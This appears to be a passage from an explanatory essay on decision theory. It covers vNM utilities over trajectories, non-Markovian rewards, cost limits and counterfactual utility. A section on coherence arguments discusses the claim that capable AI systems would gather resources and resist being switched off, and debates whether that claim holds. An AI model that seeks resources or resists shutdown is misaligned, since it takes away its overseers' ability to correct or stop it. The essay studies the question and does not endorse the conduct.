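Some preferences can't be expressed as rewards even after information is added to the state. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to take 0 or 1 more. It values a policy at the expected total minus k times the variance of the total. Always taking 1 has an expected total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking the opposite of the first amount always gives exactly 1, which is better if k is above 2. Bowling and colleagues suggest expanding the state, for example with the first amount, so that the agent can follow this policy. But a dislike of variance violates independence, so no utility over trajectories represents the full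 ranking, however detailed the state.

### How much of the past to remember

When preferences do depend on the past, the agent rarely needs to remember all of it. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies problems with a fixed number of steps in which past consumption or experience can change a person's tastes and attitudes to risk. It derives the smallest sufficient memory from the preferences themselves.

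Haskell treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain equivalent after any shared next step. The state then needs to record only which group of equivalent histories the agent's history belongs to. He proves that no smaller memory would allow the agent to evaluate plans recursively.

For example, suppose the patrol robot makes ten trips, and the designer wants it to visit each corridor at least once. Before the last trip there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories, but the robot needs to distinguish only three cases: it has visited only the left corridor, only the right, or both.

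Economists often choose the extra information, such as a person's wealth or a measure of habit, in advance. Haskell instead derives it from the preferences. He also allows attitudes to risk that don't fit expected utility, so his result covers more than vNM agents. But it assumes we already know how the person would rank plans after every history, which would be hard to find out in practice.

### Combining work and play

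Even if each of an agent's aims has a Markov reward, their sum may not. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can work or play each day. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

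| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But a person who judges the plans again tomorrow will find the same plan best and play another day. If this continues, the person plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

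The sum of the two totals is a valid vNM utility over trajectories, but it violates memorylessness. With no earlier days, playing for one day and then working has a value of 3.20, while working every day has a value of 3.00. After a first day of play, the same two continuations have values of 3.18 and 3.20, so the ranking reverses.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each aim and the combined preference are dynamically consistent and meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, so the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. With fixed weights, one discount for the sum can match the discount of every aim only if the aims all have the same discount.

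We can solve this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, we multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount. If both weights start at 1, after one day of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person now prefers to work, as planned. The state needs only one extra number for each aim, its current weight.

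This keeps the person to the original plan, but it also means that every later day is planned around the first day's preferences. That may be unwelcome if tastes change, or if the "days" are generations with different views. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which each new weight is an average of the updated old weight and the aim's current starting weight. If the old weight counts for enough, the person in the example still plays once and then works.

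## What does having a utility function over trajectories rule out?

Any deterministic policy, however pointless, maximises the expected value of some vNM utility over trajectories, so the axioms rule out no such policy. They do rule out objectives that depend on the probabilities of trajectories in a way that no probability-weighted average of utilities can match.

### Every deterministic policy maximises something

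Let π be a policy that names one action after each possible past. Give a trajectory utility 1 if all its actions are the ones π names, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π gets utility 1 whatever the environment does, and no policy can have a higher expected utility. Any other policy's expected utility is the probability that it never departs from π. This equals 1 only if the policy departs solely after pasts that never occur, and then the two policies lead to the same lottery.

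Suppose a robot stays at the depot when the stairs are dry and climbs them when they are wet. It delivers one parcel in ten on time and destroys two in ten. This policy is optimal if "dry, stays at depot", "wet, stairs, on time" and "wet, stairs, fall" have utility 1 and all other sequences have utility 0. "Stairs" then has expected utility 0.3, while "ramp" and "stairs only if dry" have 0. This utility function needs more detailed trajectories than a to d, which don't distinguish a safe climb on wet stairs from one on dry stairs.

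A policy that randomises can tie for best, but no mixture is better than its best component. An agent that strictly prefers a coin toss between "stairs" and "ramp" to either option therefore has no vNM utility over these trajectories.

### Does coherence imply goals?

Some AI researchers argue that a capable enough system will act as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it would waste resources. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critical essay, collects several versions of this claim. The claim can seem to imply that such a system will pursue goals, and so will gather resources and resist being switched off.

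In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to that step. He argued that maximising a utility doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility and not all behaviour is goal-directed. His example was a robot that just twitches. It perfectly maximises the utility that gives 1 to what it actually does and 0 to everything else, but it has no reason to protect itself. A robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would have such a reason, so it could be dangerous. Grace (2021) points out that others had already observed that any behaviour fits some utility.

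The same freedom weakens money-pump arguments. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of an airline passenger who flies out and back. She has paid to end up where she started, but she has no complaint, because she wanted the trip. Likewise, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple may value that sequence of swaps.

Shah's argument is valid, so the replies to it add a condition beyond the existence of a utility function. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. To predict a chess program, it is usually easier to ask which move would help it win than to work through its code. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one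 that models the whole world and looks up the utility of each movement, and predicts just as well.

Shah answered that a system may pass this test only because we don't understand how it works. Many people can best predict their laptop by imagining that it wants something, but that gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter added that to find out whether a utility function predicts a system well, we have to work out what the system will do, and by then we could directly answer the question that worries us.

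A second reply appeals to lotteries. The proof above fits a utility to one policy, but a vNM utility must also fit the agent's choices between other lotteries over the same trajectories. Suppose a designer reads a forecast of the risk of a fall before choosing a policy. The designer strictly prefers the stairs at a risk of 10%, the ramp at 30%, and the stairs again at 50%. No utility over a, b and d allows this, because

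0.7a + 0.3d = ½(0.9a + 0.1d) + ½(0.5a + 0.5d).

If both lotteries on the right are better than b, then so is their mixture.

However, the conflict disappears if the trajectory includes the forecast. "On time after a 30% forecast" is then a different outcome from "on time after a 10% forecast", and we can give it a lower utility. The axioms therefore restrict choices only if we settle what counts as a trajectory before looking at the choices.

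One can also restrict what the utility function depends on. If it depends only on the final state, and the agent prefers more money to less, then paying to swap fruit in a circle is a mistake. This restriction excludes a lot of behaviour, but it doesn't follow from the axioms. There are empirical reasons to expect something like it in AI systems, since developers often train them on results, which tends to remove wasteful detours. The conclusion that a system pursues goals then depends mainly on facts about its training, and little on the vNM theorem. Grace takes a position between the two sides, treating coherence as a force that pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour.

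### A limit on expected cost

Engineers often use objectives that are not weighted averages over trajectories. A common one is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit, here 0.5. Let there be three trajectories, x, y and z:

| Lottery | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 1 | No |
| y | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| z | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| ½x + ½z | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
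| ½y + ½z | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Every lottery within the limit ranks above every lottery beyond it, and within the limit a higher expected reward is better. So y is better than x. But when we mix each equally with z, the mixture with x is within the limit and has ten times the reward of the mixture with y. The ranking reverses, which violates independence.

Continuity fails too. Since y ≻ z ≻ x, continuity requires some mixture of y and x to be exactly as good as z, but none is. The mixture py + (1−p)x has expected cost 1−p and expected reward 10 − 9p. If p is at least ½, the mixture is within the limit and better than z, because its expected reward is at least 1. If p is below ½, the mixture is beyond the limit and worse than z.

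The Archimedean version of continuity fails for other lotteries. The lottery ½x + ½z is better than y, and y is better than x, but mixing any more x into ½x + ½z, however little, makes it worse than y.

The usual substitute for a limit is a penalty, where the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. The utilities of x, y and z are then 10 − λ, 1 and 0, so the agent chooses x if λ is below 9 and y if λ is above 9. The best lottery under the original objective is ½x + ½y, with a reward of 5.5, and it is optimal under the penalty only if λ is exactly 9. But x is then equally good, although it breaks the limit, so a penalty can't reproduce the original ranking.

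A limit on the cost of each run doesn't cause this problem, because the designer can give a low utility to every trajectory that exceeds the limit.

### Which objectives can a trajectory utility express?

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. They considered only policies that depend on the current state. One of the 17 is a vNM utility over trajectories. The main results for it are:

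| Objective | Can a trajectory utility always express it? |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum of rewards | Yes |
| Rewards that depend on a finite memory of the past | Yes |
| Average reward in the long run | Yes |
| Probability that a run satisfies a logical formula, such as "eventually arrives" | Yes |
| Expected value of any function of a run's total reward | Yes |
| Any function of the expected total reward | No |
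| Rewards minus a penalty that depends on how the policy randomises | No |
| Lexicographic ranking of several expected rewards | No |
| Preferences about what a policy would do in states it never reaches | No |

The fifth row gives as much freedom as an arbitrary utility over trajectories, because we can choose rewards and a discount so that no two trajectories have the same total. If there are at most nine kinds of step, for example, we can reward them with the digits 1 to 9 and discount by a factor of 10. The decimal digits of the total then list the trajectory's steps in order, so a function of the total can assign any utility we like to each trajectory. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a computer with finite precision couldn't always distinguish such totals.

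The sixth row differs from the fifth only in taking the expectation before applying the function. Their example is an objective that requires a policy to produce a certain trajectory with a probability of at least one half, and treats all such probabilities as equally good. A utility function can't express this, because it would have to value that trajectory above the others, and then a higher probability would always be better.

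We can check this with two trajectories, success s and failure f. The objective makes a 90% chance of success and a 50% chance equally good. For a utility u, that requires

0.9u(s) + 0.1u(f) = 0.5u(s) + 0.5u(f),

so u(s) = u(f). But then a 10% chance of success would be just as good, although it misses the threshold.

The problem may not show up when there are only a few policies to rank. Suppose the designer wants the robot to be on time at least half the time. "Stairs" and "stairs only if dry" both pass, and "ramp" fails. The utilities 1, 0, ⅓ and 0 for a, b, c and d fit this ranking, since the first two policies both have an expected utility of 0.8 and "ramp" has 0. A policy that takes the stairs with probability ¾ and the ramp otherwise is on time 60% of the time, so it also passes. But under any utility that ranks "stairs" above "ramp", its expected utility lies strictly between theirs,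 so it can't tie with "stairs".

The seventh row includes the entropy bonus of softmax policies. Some lexicographic rankings fail because no real-valued function can represent them, and an expected value is a real-valued function. The last row fails because two policies that differ only in states they never reach lead to the same lottery, and so have the same expected utility.

Subramani and colleagues note that if an environment has finitely many possible trajectories, and policies matter only through their lotteries over trajectories, any ranking that a trajectory utility can't express violates independence or continuity. Anyone who accepts both axioms might therefore doubt that more expressive objectives add much.

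Sometimes a designer can keep the objective and the axioms by choosing a larger outcome. Limits on averages often come from rules about many runs, such as a budget of 500 for 1,000 runs. If the outcome is the record of all 1,000 runs, the designer can use an ordinary vNM utility that equals the total reward when the total cost is within budget and is very low otherwise. If the robot can bring about x or y at will, the best plan is to do x in exactly 500 runs and y in the rest, without flipping a coin.

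### Putting more into the outcome

Including more in the outcome can also remove violations of independence that come from regret or fairness. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either child, violates independence if the outcomes are "the first child gets it" and "the second child gets it". But a treat won in a fair toss may be a better outcome than one given as a favour. If so, the toss is not a mixture of the two gifts, and independence doesn't apply. A trajectory already records whether there was a toss. Violations from regret can be removed the same way if the outcome includes the better option that the person turned down.

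If we may add anything at all, the axioms no longer exclude much. Let V be any function that gives each lottery a number, and label each trajectory with the lottery it came from. Set

u(τ, L) = V(L) for every trajectory τ.

If every outcome of L has utility V(L), the expected utility of L is also V(L). For example, the designer who dislikes variance values "stairs" at 2.04. We could represent this by assigning 2.04 both to "on time, from the lottery 0.8a + 0.2d" and to "fall, from the lottery 0.8a + 0.2d". The expected utility is then 2.04, but nobody thinks the two outcomes are equally good.

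Strictly, the theorem would also require preferences between lotteries over these labelled outcomes. Many of these lotteries are impossible, such as one with an even chance of "fall, from a lottery with no chance of a fall". The designer's preferences over the impossible lotteries could satisfy the axioms, but no one could observe this in the designer's choices.

In *Weighing Goods*, John Broome argues that such redescription is legitimate only if the two outcomes differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly when he has turned down mountaineering, but not when he has turned down Rome. If cowardice is a good reason for a preference, staying at home counts as two outcomes, which gives him four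 in total and removes the cycle; otherwise he has only three, and his preferences are irrational because they are cyclic.

On this view, we need a theory of good reasons before we can apply the axioms. The dispute about independence, including Allais's choices, then becomes an unsettled dispute about which reasons are good. Fairness and felt disappointment are plausible reasons to distinguish outcomes. A probability that changed nothing and that nobody noticed seems a less plausible reason, but someone who accepts it can satisfy independence without changing their choices.

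### Risks that didn't come true

People often care about the risks an agent ran without coming to harm, but a trajectory leaves these out. This is why Pitis ranks prospects, each a state with a policy, instead of trajectories. If an agent might have entered a dangerous region but didn't, we can judge the risk only by assuming how it would have behaved there. It is also unclear whether people should compare what happened or what could have happened.

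Under vNM theory, labellers should compare what happened, because the probability of the bad trajectory already accounts for the risk. Suppose arriving on time by dry stairs has a utility of 1 and a fall has a utility of 0. The robot climbs wet stairs and arrives safely, but a labeller who disapproves of the gamble gives this run 0.5 instead of 1. The expected utility of "stairs" then drops from 0.80 to 0.75, although the chance of a fall is the same. The labeller has counted that chance twice, unless taking the risk was bad in itself.

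All the uncertainty in a prospect is about the future. Pitis compares prospects to the temporal lotteries that David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced in 1978. A temporal lottery specifies both when each uncertainty resolves and how probable each final result is. Kreps and Porteus kept the vNM axioms for risks that resolve at the same date, but let an agent care whether it learns a result early or late.

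For example, suppose a gamble gives a good result, worth 1, with probability p and a bad result, worth 0, otherwise. At an intermediate date, the agent squares the gamble's expected value. If it knows the result by then, the square is 1 or 0, so the gamble is worth p at the start. If it doesn't, the gamble is worth p². At p = ½ these values are ½ and ¼, so the agent prefers to know early even if it can't act on the information.

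Recording the wait in the trajectory isn't enough to capture this preference. If "wait, then good" has utility g and "wait, then bad" has utility b, the late gamble is worth pg + (1−p)b. Matching p² at p = 0 and p = 1 requires b = 0 and g = 1, but then the gamble is worth ½ at p = ½, instead of the required ¼. The trajectory would also have to record the risk the agent faced while it waited.

### Utility of what might have been

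Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, include in each outcome what the unchosen alternatives would have led to. When a physician chooses between two treatments, for example, an outcome consists of the decision d, the result y₀ that the first treatment would have, and the result y₁ that the second would have, although the patient receives only one of them. Koch et al. prove that preferences between probability distributions over such outcomes obey the four axioms exactly when the expectation of a utility u(d; y₀, y₁) represents them. The utility is again unique up to a positive affine transformation. The proof applies the vNM theorem to a larger set of outcomes.

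A physician can use such a utility to count a death that the treatment caused as worse than one it failed to prevent. Gelman and Mikhaeil objected in 2025 that utilities of this kind violate the vNM axioms and lead to absurd advice. In their example, a person must play Russian roulette with a survival chance of either 5/6 or 6/7. The utility is 1 for choosing the first gun when it spares the player and the second would have killed, ½ in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. If the two results are independent, the expected utilities are:

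- First gun: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42.
- Second gun: ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42.

So the advice is to choose the more dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in a bail decision. The first option is now to release an arrested person before trial, the second is to demand cash bail, and the good result is that the person isn't rearrested. Bail then prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it may reasonably choose release. The problem in roulette was that the utility described what matters there badly, not that it was incoherent.

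The axioms can still fail if we look only at realised results. Suppose three lotteries each yield one of three numbers with equal probability: A yields 2, 4 or 9, B yields 1, 6 or 8, and C yields 3, 5 or 7. An agent wants its number to beat the one it would have got from the rejected lottery. If the draws are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, so the agent's choices form a cycle. There is no cycle in the larger set of outcomes, because "choosing A over B" and "choosing A over C" are different options.

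The drawback of this coherence is that independence can't restrict choices between rival decisions in its usual way, by letting us cancel a common part. Every outcome includes the decision that led to it, so two rival decisions never share an outcome. Koch and colleagues use this to reconcile the common-ratio effect with the axiom, by including regret in the utility. The axioms still restrict comparisons across situations, such as whether to introduce a policy in one city or in another. Those comparisons also make the utility unique, since many combinations of utilities and beliefs fit the choices made in a single situation.

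A further axiom restores the ordinary theory, in which utility depends only on the decision, the patient's characteristics and the realised result. It requires indifference between two distributions if the decision, the patient's characteristics and the probabilities of the realised result are the same, even if the distributions differ in what would have happened under other decisions.

A weaker axiom allows utility to depend on the other results, but not on how they are correlated with the realised one. The utility is then a sum of separate terms, one for each possible treatment. Only utilities of this form have an expected value that data can always determine, because no patient's record shows what both treatments would have done. The roulette utility isn't of this form, so applying it requires an assumption about how the two results are related. Gelman and Mikhaeil assumed they were independent.
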